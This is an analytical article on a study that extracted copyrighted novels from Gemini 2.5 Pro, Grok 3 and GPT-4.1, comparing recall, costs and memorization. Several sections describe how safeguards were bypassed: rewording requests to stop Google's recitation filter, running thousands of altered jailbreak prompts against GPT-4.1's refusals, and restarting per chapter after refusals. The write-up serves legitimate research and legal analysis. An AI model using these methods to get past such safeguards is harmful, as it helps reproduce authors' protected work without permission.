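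## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which needed no jailbreak

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 each reproduced most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* without a jailbreak, but neither reproduced as much as 15% of any other book. That novel accounts for 76% of the matched words in Gemini's twelve runs and 63% of those in Grok's.

### What "no jailbreak" means

Both models followed the plain Phase 1 instruction for all twelve books that went on to Phase 2. The paper does not list their Phase 1 scores, so readers know only that each score reached the pass mark.

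"No jailbreak" describes only how the models responded to the first instruction. Gemini never refused to continue an opening, but Google's separate output filter interfered in Phase 2. In early trials, after a number of requests to continue, Google's programming interface stopped returning text and sent an empty reply with a link to documentation about its guardrails against reciting copyrighted material.

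The researchers reduced the number of empty replies from Gemini by changing a setting and rewording their request to continue. Gemini still returned some in the later runs. The researchers' program tried again after each one, and every empty reply counted toward the limit of 300 requests per run.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning study that Cooper criticized, ran into the same filter. Its researchers, quoted in London Freelance's *Once more, with feeling*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response marked "RECITATION". They argued that such a filter implies that Google keeps copies of the books. The filter must compare the output with something, but short digital fingerprints might be enough, so the filter alone does not prove that Google stores the full texts.

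On their project page, Ahmed and colleagues label both models "not jailbroken". The label is accurate for Phase 1 but more debatable for Gemini in Phase 2. In that phase, the researchers reworded a request to stop a safeguard from interfering, which is close to what "jailbreak" usually means. The paper limits the claim to Phase 1 and acknowledges that the Phase 2 experiments evaded safeguards.

A subheading in The Decoder went further than the paper, claiming that two models "hand over books without resistance". Each model reproduced most of just one book, and Gemini's filter did resist.

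The results also don't show what an ordinary user would have gotten. The researchers used the programming interfaces, which let a customer change settings that a chat page may not offer. They report trying the procedure on the chat pages for ChatGPT and Claude, but not on those for Gemini or Grok. They didn't try the jailbreak on Gemini or Grok either, so they don't know whether it would have produced more text.

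Phase 1 needed only a plain request, which may still matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: short outputs, apart from Harry Potter

In its Harry Potter run, Gemini generated 75,935 words, of which 60,974 matched the book. Recall was 74.0%, or 76.8% according to the paper's main text. The longest passage was 9,070 words, about 11% of the novel. It is the longest the paper reports for any model, and more than 2,400 words longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest from the same book.

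But the copy was less complete than Claude's. It lacked 21,408 of the book's words and had 14,961 extra ones. Some of the extra words may be repeats, since Gemini tended to repeat itself.

| Book | Requests to continue | Words generated | Matched words | Match share of the output | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 171 | 75,935 | 60,974 | 80.3% | 74.0% | $2.44 |
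| *The Great Gatsby* | 218 | 5,635 | 4,519 | 80.2% | 9.4% | $0.35 |
| *1984* | 300 | 29,873 | 5,913 | 19.8% | 5.9% | $0.44 |
| *The Hobbit* | 188 | 5,721 | 4,921 | 86.0% | 5.2% | $0.52 |
| *Frankenstein* | 204 | 6,145 | 1,684 | 27.4% | 2.4% | $0.38 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 54 | 4,359 | 998 | 22.9% | 1.0% | $0.06 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 173 | 3,165 | 701 | 22.1% | 1.0% | $0.36 |
| *Beloved* | 81 | 7,421 | 360 | 4.9% | 0.4% | $0.85 |
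| *A Game of Thrones* | 166 | 29,224 | 355 | 1.2% | 0.1% | $0.36 |
| *Catch-22* | 286 | 17,092 | 157 | 0.9% | 0.1% | $0.30 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 223 | 16,979 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $0.34 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 264 | 6,300 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $0.31 |

Recall for *The Hobbit* and *The Great Gatsby* was low mostly because Gemini generated so little text. Its output for *The Hobbit* was only 6.0% as long as the novel, which limited recall to that percentage, and recall reached 5.2%. For *The Great Gatsby*, the maximum possible recall was 11.7%, and recall reached 9.4%. The match share for *The Hobbit* was even higher than for Harry Potter. There is no sign in these two runs that Gemini had run out of memorized text when they ended.

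For *A Game of Thrones*, by contrast, Gemini generated 29,224 words from one starting point, but only 355 matched the book, in passages of no more than 138 words. It had evidently left the original story early, and a longer run would probably have added little. The same goes for *The Da Vinci Code*, where Gemini passed Phase 1 and then produced nearly 17,000 words with no match long enough to count.

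Most of Gemini's replies were short. They averaged 444 words in the Harry Potter run, but 30 or fewer in the runs for *The Hobbit*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, even though the table's request counts leave out empty replies. A model that has merely started writing its own version of a story can usually continue at length, so something else probably cut these replies short. Possible causes include Google's filter and the settings the researchers chose for Gemini.

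### How Gemini's settings affected recall

Because Gemini often repeated itself, the researchers tried two settings that discourage repetition. The frequency penalty lowers a token's chance of being chosen a little more each time the token appears. The presence penalty lowers it by a fixed amount once the token has appeared.

Either penalty can help a model break out of a loop, but it can also push the model away from the correct text. A novel uses "the" thousands of times and its main character's name on almost every page. To copy the novel accurately, a model has to keep choosing those tokens, however often it has used them.

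The researchers tuned the settings on the first Harry Potter book. They considered three maximum reply lengths and three values for each of the two penalties, or 27 combinations in all. One reply length always gave the highest recall, so they fixed it and compared the nine combinations of penalties. They used the best combination in the main runs for all twelve books.

This method favours Harry Potter in two ways. First, its 74.0% is the best of several results for the book, so some of it may be luck. To illustrate with invented numbers, if all nine combinations were equally good and recall varied randomly around 60% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the best of nine runs would average about 75%. Second, the other eleven books were tested with settings chosen for Harry Potter.

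The researchers later tried all nine combinations on every book and found that recall could vary widely. The main settings gave the best result for Harry Potter but not for *The Great Gatsby*. With other settings, they extracted more of *The Great Gatsby* from Gemini than the 9.4% in the table.

The token counts suggest that *1984* was also a poor fit. The Gemini trials on that book generated 1,029,004 tokens in total. If there were nine trials, the average was about 114,000 tokens, or some 85,000 words, nearly three times the length of the main run. The 5.9% in the table comes from an unusually short attempt, though a longer one would not necessarily have contained more of the book.

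Gemini 2.5 Pro's main Harry Potter run cost $2.44, but all its trials on that book together cost $171.26, about half of the $338 that the researchers spent on Gemini trials for all twelve books. Someone who already had the right settings could have repeated the result cheaply, but finding those settings cost more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's whole Harry Potter run.

### Grok 3: long outputs with few matches

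Grok generated 72,078 words in its Harry Potter run, and 56,870 of them matched. Recall was 69.0%, or 70.3% according to the main text, and the longest passage was 6,337 words. Unlike with Gemini, the researchers did not search across combinations of penalties for Grok, but they did choose some of its settings after early trials.

| Book | Requests to continue | Words generated | Matched words | Match share of the output | Recall | Cost |
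|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 52 | 72,078 | 56,870 | 78.9% | 69.0% | $8.16 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 182 | 11,255 | 7,118 | 63.2% | 14.8% | $25.67 |
| *1984* | 23 | 22,052 | 9,638 | 43.7% | 9.6% | $0.94 |
| *The Hobbit* | 115 | 130,369 | 6,910 | 5.3% | 7.2% | $23.40 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 245 | 96,705 | 2,611 | 2.7% | 3.5% | $152.23 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 300 | 74,153 | 2,344 | 3.2% | 2.3% | $167.76 |
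| *Frankenstein* | 300 | 20,417 | 1,052 | 5.2% | 1.5% | $77.12 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 195 | 251,025 | 3,749 | 1.5% | 1.3% | $42.36 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 300 | 25,679 | 100 | 0.4% | 0.1% | $66.95 |
| *Beloved* | 66 | 26,454 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $26.32 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 66 | 25,965 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $26.44 |
| *Catch-22* | 125 | 3,507 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $7.87 |

Several of Grok's low scores, unlike Gemini's, came from long outputs that mostly didn't match the books. Its version of *The Catcher in the Rye* is 31% longer than the novel, but only 2,611 of its 96,705 words matched. Its version of *The Hobbit* is 37% longer than the original and has a match share of 5.3%. These two runs and the one for *A Game of Thrones* produced about 478,000 words, of which about 13,000 matched.

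Grok 3 followed Salinger closely for a while. In one paragraph of *The Catcher in the Rye* that the paper prints, it wrote "kick" where the novel has "bang" and simplified a contraction, but otherwise kept almost every word. The researchers noticed that the unmatched text from all four models often reused a book's characters, plot and themes. They did not measure how much of Grok's additional text did this and how much was repetition or passages in the wrong order.

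Grok refused only once in the twelve runs. On the 24th request to continue *1984*, it offered instead to carry on the story "in a way that respects the source material". The run ended there, so the 9.6% recall is a poor measure of how much of the novel Grok had memorized.

According to the paper, Grok was producing verbatim text until it refused. That is hard to reconcile with the results table, where 12,414 of the 22,052 generated words are unmatched. Repeated passages or frequent small errors could explain some of the difference, but the paper does not discuss it.

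Three of the other runs used all 300 requests allowed. The researchers had set that limit for both Gemini and Grok because early outputs drifted from the books before reaching it. The remaining eight runs stopped after 52 to 245 requests. Server errors ended some of them, but the paper does not list which ones.

This uncertainty affects the Harry Potter result, because the output was 10,304 words shorter than the novel. If a server error ended the run and Grok would otherwise have reproduced the next 10,304 words perfectly, recall would have reached 81.5%. If Grok had already written a closing phrase, server errors would not explain the missing text.

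### Problems with the token counts and costs

The paper gives two output lengths for Grok's Harry Potter run that cannot both describe the whole run. The results table lists 72,078 generated words, which should be about 97,000 tokens, but the cost table lists only 24,474 output tokens.

The token count is the more doubtful of the two. The researchers calculated recall by comparing Grok's text with the book, and 56,870 matched words could not fit into 24,474 tokens. The cost table also lists 2,112,619 input tokens for 52 requests, or about 40,600 per request. The conversation could hardly have averaged that length if Grok wrote only 24,474 tokens in all.

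Grok's runs for *1984*, *The Hobbit* and *A Game of Thrones* have the same problem, with far fewer listed tokens than words. The other eight runs have too many tokens, between 1.9 and 3.0 per word.

These counts matter for the cost because the researchers appear to have calculated one from the other. Every cost in Grok's table equals the sum of three charges:

cost = $3 per million input tokens + $0.75 per million cached tokens + $15 per million output tokens

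Cached tokens are input that the company's system has already processed in an earlier request. In each of the twelve rows, they are 91.7% of the input tokens. Runs of such different lengths would be unlikely to share the same percentage, so the researchers probably estimated the cached tokens with a formula instead of recording them for each run.

Adding the missing output tokens would raise the cost of the Harry Potter run by only about $1.10, from $8.16 to $9.25. An error in the number of requests would matter more. At the maximum reply length the paper gives for Grok, 52 replies could hold far fewer than 72,078 words. If the run took several times as many requests, each including the conversation so far, it probably cost tens of dollars. The figure of about $8, which The Decoder repeats, is therefore a rough estimate and quite possibly too low.

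Gemini's figures have similar problems. Six runs have fewer listed output tokens than words. For *Catch-22*, for example, the paper lists 3,579 output tokens and 17,092 generated words. The output figures for the Harry Potter run are consistent, with 104,955 tokens for 75,935 words, or 1.38 tokens per word.

The input token count for Gemini's Harry Potter run also looks too low. The paper lists 207,589 input tokens for 171 requests, or about 1,200 per request. If every request had included the whole conversation, the total would have been about 9 million tokens. The researchers may have sent only the most recent text each time, or the table may leave out most of the input.

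The $2.44 figure may also be unreliable because the Harry Potter trials used 24 times as many tokens as Gemini's main run but cost 70 times as much. At the trials' average cost per token, the main run would have cost about $7, still far less than the $120 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These problems don't change recall, but they make it harder to tell how many requests a result took and how much it would have cost to repeat.

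### Google and xAI

Of these two companies, the researchers report an acknowledgement only from Google, and neither gave The Atlantic an interview.

According to the magazine's article, Google wrote that language models store "patterns in human language", not copies of their training data. Gemini's 9,070-word passage from Harry Potter is as hard to reconcile with that claim as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's copy of *1984*. Google's filter also shows that the company had foreseen that its models might recite copyrighted text.

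## GPT-4.1, which refused after the first chapter

GPT-4.1 produced the least text from the books of the four models, and all nine of its main runs ended in a refusal. Those runs yielded 11,110 matched words, compared with about 481,500 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's twelve. All the matched text came from first chapters. Further tests showed that the model had memorized more than these runs extracted.

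### The Harry Potter run

The plain instruction failed on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the jailbreak produced its best reply on the 5,179th attempt. That reply scored 0.914, above the pass mark of 0.6.

In Phase 2, GPT-4.1 answered 31 requests to continue, out of a maximum of 200. Its last reply before refusing was "That is the end of Chapter One." By then it had generated 4,315 words, of which 3,182 matched the book. The longest matching passage was 821 words. Recall was 3.9%, or 4.0% according to the main text and the project page of Ahmed and colleagues.

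That percentage makes the copying look smaller than it was. The novel's 17 chapters average about 4,850 words, so a perfect copy of one average chapter would give a recall of only 5.9%. GPT-4.1's matched words amount to about two thirds of an average chapter.

The paper puts the cost of the run at $1.37, which is probably too high. OpenAI's billing system was returning errors when the researchers wrote the paper, so they estimated costs from token counts. They list 79,825 output tokens for this run, but 4,315 words should take only about 5,800 tokens. At the prices they used, 31 requests producing that much text would have cost about 25 cents. The same table gives costs for *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*, though GPT-4.1 had no main Phase 2 run on either book, so some of the table's figures may come from other experiments.

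### Results for the other books

GPT-4.1 passed Phase 1 on ten of the thirteen books. It failed on *The Duchess War*, as all four models did, and on two books that the other three models passed.

| Book | Phase 1 | Requests to continue | Words generated | Matched words | Match share of the output | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Passed | 31 | 4,315 | 3,182 | 73.7% | 3.9% |
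| *1984* | Passed | 61 | 5,064 | 3,585 | 70.8% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | Passed | 33 | 1,801 | 1,377 | 76.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | Passed | 4 | 6,723 | 1,867 | 27.8% | 2.0% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | Passed | 37 | 2,014 | 531 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| *Beloved* | Passed | 3 | 340 | 129 | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | Passed | 0 | 132 | 108 | 81.8% | 0.1% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | Passed | 15 | 4,219 | 226 | 5.4% | 0.1% |
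| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | Passed | 1 | 206 | 105 | 51.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | Passed | No main run | – | – | – | – |
| *Catch-22* | Failed (0.533) | No main run | – | – | – | – |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | Failed (0.280) | No main run | – | – | – | – |

The refusals mattered most for *1984*, *Frankenstein* and the first Harry Potter book. More than 70% of the output matched in each run, so there was probably more text to extract when the model refused. In the runs for *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye* and *A Game of Thrones*, most of the output did not match even before the refusal, so a longer run might have added less.

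Three of the smallest results are barely above the 100-word minimum for a match. *The Hunger Games* is the weakest of them because GPT-4.1 refused the first request to continue, so all 108 matched words come from the Phase 1 reply. These words are from the novel's opening, the part that other publications are most likely to quote.

These short runs also contradict the common claim, made in PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models*, that GPT-4.1 consistently refused after reaching the end of a chapter. That fits the first Harry Potter book, but an output of 132 words, or even 340, is far too short to have reached the end of a chapter in *The Hunger Games* or *Beloved*.

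A few of the refusals could in principle have been false alarms. The program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to", which also occur in novels. But *Frankenstein* contains both, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-complete copy of it ran for 374 requests, so the program can't have stopped at every such phrase. The researchers describe all the GPT-4.1 runs as ending in refusals.

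Two figures in the table need caution. The 226 matched words for *A Game of Thrones* come from the appendix, but the main text reports none. The request count for *The Hobbit* looks wrong because, at the maximum reply length the paper gives, the Phase 1 reply and four continuations could hold only about a third of the 6,723 words listed. That run's token count fits the word count, so the model probably answered more than four requests.

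The missing runs for *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code* probably make little difference to GPT-4.1's total, since the other three models passed Phase 1 on both books and then reproduced less than 1% of either. The missing run for *The Great Gatsby* matters more, because GPT-4.1 continued the book's opening perfectly on the fifth attempt. The paper doesn't explain why the main results include no Phase 2 run for that book.

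### How many attempts the jailbreak took

According to the paper, GPT-4.1 almost always needed far more jailbreak attempts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often 10 to 1,000 times as many. The counts for individual books are less uniform than this suggests. The table covers the ten books on which both models passed, and N is again the number of attempts to reach the best score.

| Book | N for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | N for GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1's N ÷ Claude's N | GPT-4.1's best score |
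|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 | 7,842 | 1,307 | 0.968 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 23 | 9,949 | 433 | 0.884 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 6 | 1,405 | 234 | 1.000 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 6 | 213 | 36 | 0.608 |
| *1984* | 6 | 183 | 31 | 1.000 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 258 | 5,179 | 20 | 0.914 |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 42 | 7 | 1.000 |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
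| *The Great Gatsby* | 6 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.000 |
| *Frankenstein* | 43 | 24 | 0.6 | 1.000 |

GPT-4.1 needed at least 20 times as many attempts for six of the ten books. The counts were almost equal for *The Hobbit* and *The Great Gatsby*, and GPT-4.1 needed fewer attempts for *Frankenstein*.

Each count comes from a single random search, so luck has a large effect on it. If every attempt has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, a search will take 1,000 attempts on average, but about one search in 20 will succeed within 50 attempts and about one in 20 will need 3,000 or more.

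Dividing one such count by another makes the uncertainty worse. If two models are equally easy to jailbreak and success is rare on each attempt, the chance that the first needs at least *r* times as many attempts as the second is approximately:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

A ratio of 20 or more, like the one for the first Harry Potter book, would therefore occur by luck about once in 21 comparisons. For *A Game of Thrones*, the formula gives about one chance in 1,300, so luck is a much poorer explanation for that result.

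The ten ratios are not independent, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an N of 6 for six of these books, probably because the same altered instruction worked on all of them. If that instruction had come later in the sequence, all six ratios might have been smaller. GPT-4.1 likewise has an N of 24 for both *The Hobbit* and *Frankenstein*, so one successful alteration may account for both near-equal results.

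The attempt counts are also hard to compare because the best scores differ. Claude scored 1.0 on its 258th attempt at the first Harry Potter book, whereas GPT-4.1 scored 0.914 on its 5,179th. If the search continued after a pass, the N for an imperfect score shows only which of up to 10,000 replies happened to score highest. Four of GPT-4.1's passes have imperfect scores, including the three with the highest counts.

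The counts suggest that GPT-4.1 was harder to jailbreak with this instruction, but they don't reliably show how much harder. A better test would repeat the search many times for each book, in different random orders, and compare the average number of attempts before the first pass. It would also use several instructions, since one that works poorly on GPT-4.1 may work well on another model.

Only two of the twelve books that Claude passed took more than 43 jailbreak attempts: the first Harry Potter book, with 258, and *The Da Vinci Code*, with 2,143. PPC Land incorrectly reports that Claude's jailbreaks often took hundreds of attempts.

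### Why a refusal does not show that the text is missing

A refusal ends a run before anyone can see what the model would have written next. *The Files are in the Computer*, by Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2024), explains that a model memorizes text during training, while the design of the whole system affects whether that text appears in the output. A safeguard can therefore block a passage that remains in the model's parameters.

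The researchers tested this by restarting GPT-4.1 at each chapter. They gave it the chapter's first sentence, used the jailbreak to get a continuation, and asked for the rest of the chapter. A refusal in one chapter no longer prevented them from testing the next. They also kept trying after refusals, which they had not done in the main runs.

These chapter runs recovered more text than the main runs. The researchers supplied only the opening sentence of each chapter, so the model had memorized long passages that it did not produce when it started from page one.

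The totals are not comparable with those of the main runs because the researchers supplied more of the book. For the first Harry Potter novel, a full set of chapter runs uses 17 opening sentences instead of one. Those sentences are a tiny part of the novel, but each restarts the model from the original text, which never happens during a main run.

The researchers also combined the matches from many runs into one total for each book, whereas a main result comes from a single run. Because they both restarted the model and persisted after refusals, measuring how much each change contributed would require runs with only one of them.

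The GPT-4.1 experiments on the first Harry Potter book generated 932,170 output tokens in total, about eight times the length of the novel. This gives some idea of the extra effort, though discarded replies may account for many of the tokens. The experiments on all eleven books in the cost table came to at most about $122, roughly as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Harry Potter run alone.

GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one, even with the temperature set to zero. If the model version stayed the same, so did its parameters, and the memorized text cannot have disappeared and returned between the two requests. Chance therefore partly determined where a main run ended, and another run might have gone further or stopped sooner.

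A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* extracted book text from GPT-4o and two other models after fine-tuning, according to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies*. This is weaker evidence than the chapter runs, which tested GPT-4.1 itself, because the study used a loose score and detailed prompts.

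GPT-4.1's refusals don't show how much more text it had memorized and could have produced, and for some books that may be very little. It output only 129 matched words from *Beloved* before refusing, but the other three models didn't refuse and still reproduced no more than 2% of the novel.

### Four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* on the ChatGPT page

In an early trial, the researchers gave the ChatGPT web page the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and extracted the first four chapters, but they could not reliably do the same through the programming interface. The novel has nine chapters and 48,177 words, so four chapters of average length would come to about 21,400 words, nearly twice GPT-4.1's matched words from all nine main runs combined.

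The researchers suggest that their figures for the programming interface may understate what ordinary users could extract, but their evidence is one informal trial with one book, *The Great Gatsby*. They don't report a recall figure for the trial or say which model was answering. The book is also in the public domain in the United States, so the result might not apply to a book in copyright.

The trial shows that the one-chapter limit does not hold across all of OpenAI's products. A company can use different instructions, filters and settings for a model on its chat page and in its programming interface. Even if both used the same model, these differences could change how soon it refused.

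### OpenAI's response

OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' notice, but the paper reports no substantive reply. The company argues in its copyright cases that ChatGPT very rarely reproduces protected text.

When *The New York Times* alleged that GPT-4 could reproduce its articles nearly word for word, OpenAI responded, according to The Atlantic, that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" and that normal people don't use its products that way. The company also called such reproduction a rare bug that it was working to eliminate. OpenAI could make a similar objection to the main GPT-4.1 runs, for which the researchers sent thousands of altered instructions, but this would not explain how the model could produce an 821-word passage from Harry Potter without having memorized it.

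On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to rule in its favour without a trial in the book authors' cases. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes a section on how the company prevents regurgitation, the output of memorized text whether or not the user wants it. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the company's figure that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs regurgitated content from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words.

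At that rate, a billion conversations would include at most 700 with such text. However, the figure covers only the plaintiffs' books, and it measures how often regurgitation happens in use. Most ChatGPT users are not trying to copy a novel, so the rate could be very low even if the model had memorized many books. The Stanford–Yale study measured how much text a determined user could extract. Its scoring would exclude most of the cases OpenAI describes, because a match of a few dozen words falls short of the 100-word minimum.

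OpenAI gave a similar figure in the news publishers' cases. Its brief of 23 October, as summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), reports that the company's expert sampled 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or about one per 830,000. This figure is for news articles, which are much shorter than books and may be easier or harder to extract.

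## Which books came out and which did not

How much text the models reproduced depended heavily on the book. Twelve of the thirteen books passed Phase 1 on at least one model, and the researchers did 45 main Phase 2 runs on those books. Recall was 10% or less in 34 of the runs and above 50% in only seven. Five of the seven were Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Grok 3's runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the only book that more than one model mostly reproduced.

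That novel accounts for 197,027 of the 663,593 matched words across all 45 runs, or 30%. *Beloved*, *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code* together account for 0.6%.

### From most of a book to almost nothing

*1984*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Frankenstein* and *The Hobbit* come after the first Harry Potter novel. Only Claude reproduced these four books at length, with recall between 70% and 98%, but every other model the researchers ran on them produced more than 1,000 matched words of each.

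Claude produced almost all the matched words from *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, with only 205 coming from the other three models combined. It also produced 90% of the matched words from *The Hunger Games*.

No model reproduced more than about a tenth of *A Game of Thrones* or *The Catcher in the Rye*, but Claude and Grok both produced thousands of words from each.

The models reproduced almost none of *Beloved*, *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*. In ten runs on these three novels, they wrote 361,720 words, of which 3,927 matched the books' text. Half of the matching words came from Claude's run on *Beloved*, and four runs had none. Short outputs can't explain this, since the ten runs together produced nearly as many words as the three novels contain.

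### *The Duchess War* and the negative control

*The Duchess War*, a historical romance that Courtney Milan self-published through CreateSpace, was the only one of the thirteen books to fail Phase 1 on all four models. The evidence is stronger for Claude and GPT-4.1, which had up to 10,000 attempts each, than for Gemini and Grok, where the researchers scored only one reply from each.

The extraction may have failed even though the companies trained their models on *The Duchess War*, because a model can memorize almost none of a book in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, which includes the novel, yet Cooper and colleagues found only 0.09% of it extractable from that model. In a novel of ordinary length, that is a few hundred characters, about the size of a copyright notice, which is often all they could extract from such a book.

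Failing Phase 1 also does not rule out memorized passages later in the book, because that phase tests only the opening. A novel with a little-known first page and a much-quoted speech in the middle could fail even on models that had memorized the speech.

The negative control, the July 2025 novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, also failed Phase 1. The jailbreak gives a model thousands of chances to guess the right words, so a pass on this novel would have cast doubt on the other passes. The failure is evidence that neither the jailbreak nor the Phase 1 scoring lets lucky guesses count as a match.

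Much longer prompts do not make an unseen novel predictable either. Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama models with passages of up to 800 tokens from another 2025 novel, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Except for the copyright notice and popular quotations, the models had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of producing any given 50-token continuation from the book.

*The Duchess War*, which had been in circulation for more than a decade, failed Phase 1 in the same way as the negative control, which was a new book. A Phase 1 failure therefore doesn't show whether a book was missing from a model's training data or was included but not memorized.

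### How the Llama study measured memorization

Ahmed and colleagues took most of their books from the Llama 3.1 70B study, which has since grown. Its earlier versions covered 36 and then 50 books, while the 2026 version covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Its researchers chose 100 of the 200 books themselves and drew the other 100 at random from the nearly 200,000 in Books3.

The researchers applied the usual 50-token test to 100-token stretches of each book, starting a new stretch every ten characters. This gave about 27,000 stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated the probability of the correct continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens, rather than having the model write a continuation.

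They counted a continuation as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average. This is stricter than it sounds, since the model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, 50 times in a row. The result for a whole book is its extraction coverage:

extraction coverage = characters inside extractable continuations ÷ characters in the book

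Coverage falls as the threshold rises. For the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 96.3% at a threshold of 0.1%, 75.4% at 10% and 43.3% at 50%.

In the Llama study, the model received the real text before every continuation, so a mistake in one place did not affect the next, unlike in Phase 2. Coverage therefore estimates how much of a book the model has memorized in short pieces, whereas recall measures how much it produced in one continuous run.

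### The books common to both studies

| Book | Coverage, Llama 3.1 70B | Recall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Highest recall among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 92.3% | 74.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8% | 97.5% | 14.8% (Grok 3) |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 88.7% | 35.6% | 0.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| *Frankenstein* | 83.5% | 94.3% | 2.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
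| *1984* | 81.2% | 95.5% | 9.6% (Grok 3) |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.7% | 70.2% | 7.2% (Grok 3) |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 41.3% | 10.1% | 3.5% (Grok 3) |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 39.4% | 5.6% | 1.3% (Grok 3) |
| *Catch-22* | 15.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2% | 32.6% | 2.3% (Grok 3) |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
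| *The Duchess War* | 0.1% | Failed Phase 1 | Failed Phase 1 |

Of the twelve books that reached Phase 2, the six with the highest Llama coverage are also the six that Claude reproduced most fully. If the two sets of results were unrelated, that would happen about once in 924 times. The rank correlation between Llama's coverage and recall is 0.82 for Claude, 0.73 for Grok and 0.62 for Gemini, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

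Different companies trained these models, so the agreement between their results suggests that whether a book can be extracted depends in large part on the book and how its text circulates, not on one company's methods.

*Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* is the main exception. Llama had memorized most of it, and the limit on requests explains much of Claude's lower figure. Yet Gemini and Grok produced almost nothing from it. These two models may have memorized less of the novel, or their output may have diverged from the text early and never returned to it.

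*The Hunger Games* is an exception in the other direction. Claude reproduced more than twice as much of it as expected from Llama's coverage, so Claude has probably memorized more of the novel than Llama has.

The Llama study also reports that the Books3 file for the first Harry Potter novel ends with the first chapter of the second. If the Stanford–Yale researchers used the same file, a model that copied the novel perfectly and then stopped would score less than 100%. The extra chapter, about 3,000 words long, could also explain why the paper has two sets of recall figures for Claude and Gemini, if the researchers removed it for only one calculation, but it would not explain Grok's figures.

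### Why models memorize some books more than others

The best-supported explanation is that a model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data. Some of the evidence comes from *Beloved*. The seven largest models in the Llama study, from four companies, all memorized the same two passages of the novel. Both contain famous quotations, which Cooper and colleagues confirmed appear on many websites.

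Microsoft's Phi 4 shows that a model can memorize such passages without training on the book they appear in. Its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. When the researchers tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract text from only four small areas, all widely copied quotations. These included passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

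Repetition would also help explain why coverage is so high for old books. In Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model, coverage is 73.6% for *The Great Gatsby*, 72.6% for *Pride and Prejudice* and 65.2% for *Frankenstein*, but only 34.8% for the first Harry Potter novel. Anyone in the United States can legally post the three older books online, so a collection of web text probably contains many copies. *1984*, at 67.3%, is still in copyright in the United States but not in Britain and many other countries.

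Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is low even for some huge bestsellers: 2.7% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, 2.1% for *Gone Girl* and 1.2% for *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. Coverage probably depends on how often people copy a book's text in places where developers collect it, which can differ greatly from how many people buy the book.

Repetition is only part of the explanation, and nobody outside the companies can count the copies of each book in a production model's training data. The model also matters. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are similar in size and were both trained on Books3, but coverage of the first Harry Potter novel is nearly three times as high in Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not fully understand why models memorize some texts and not others.

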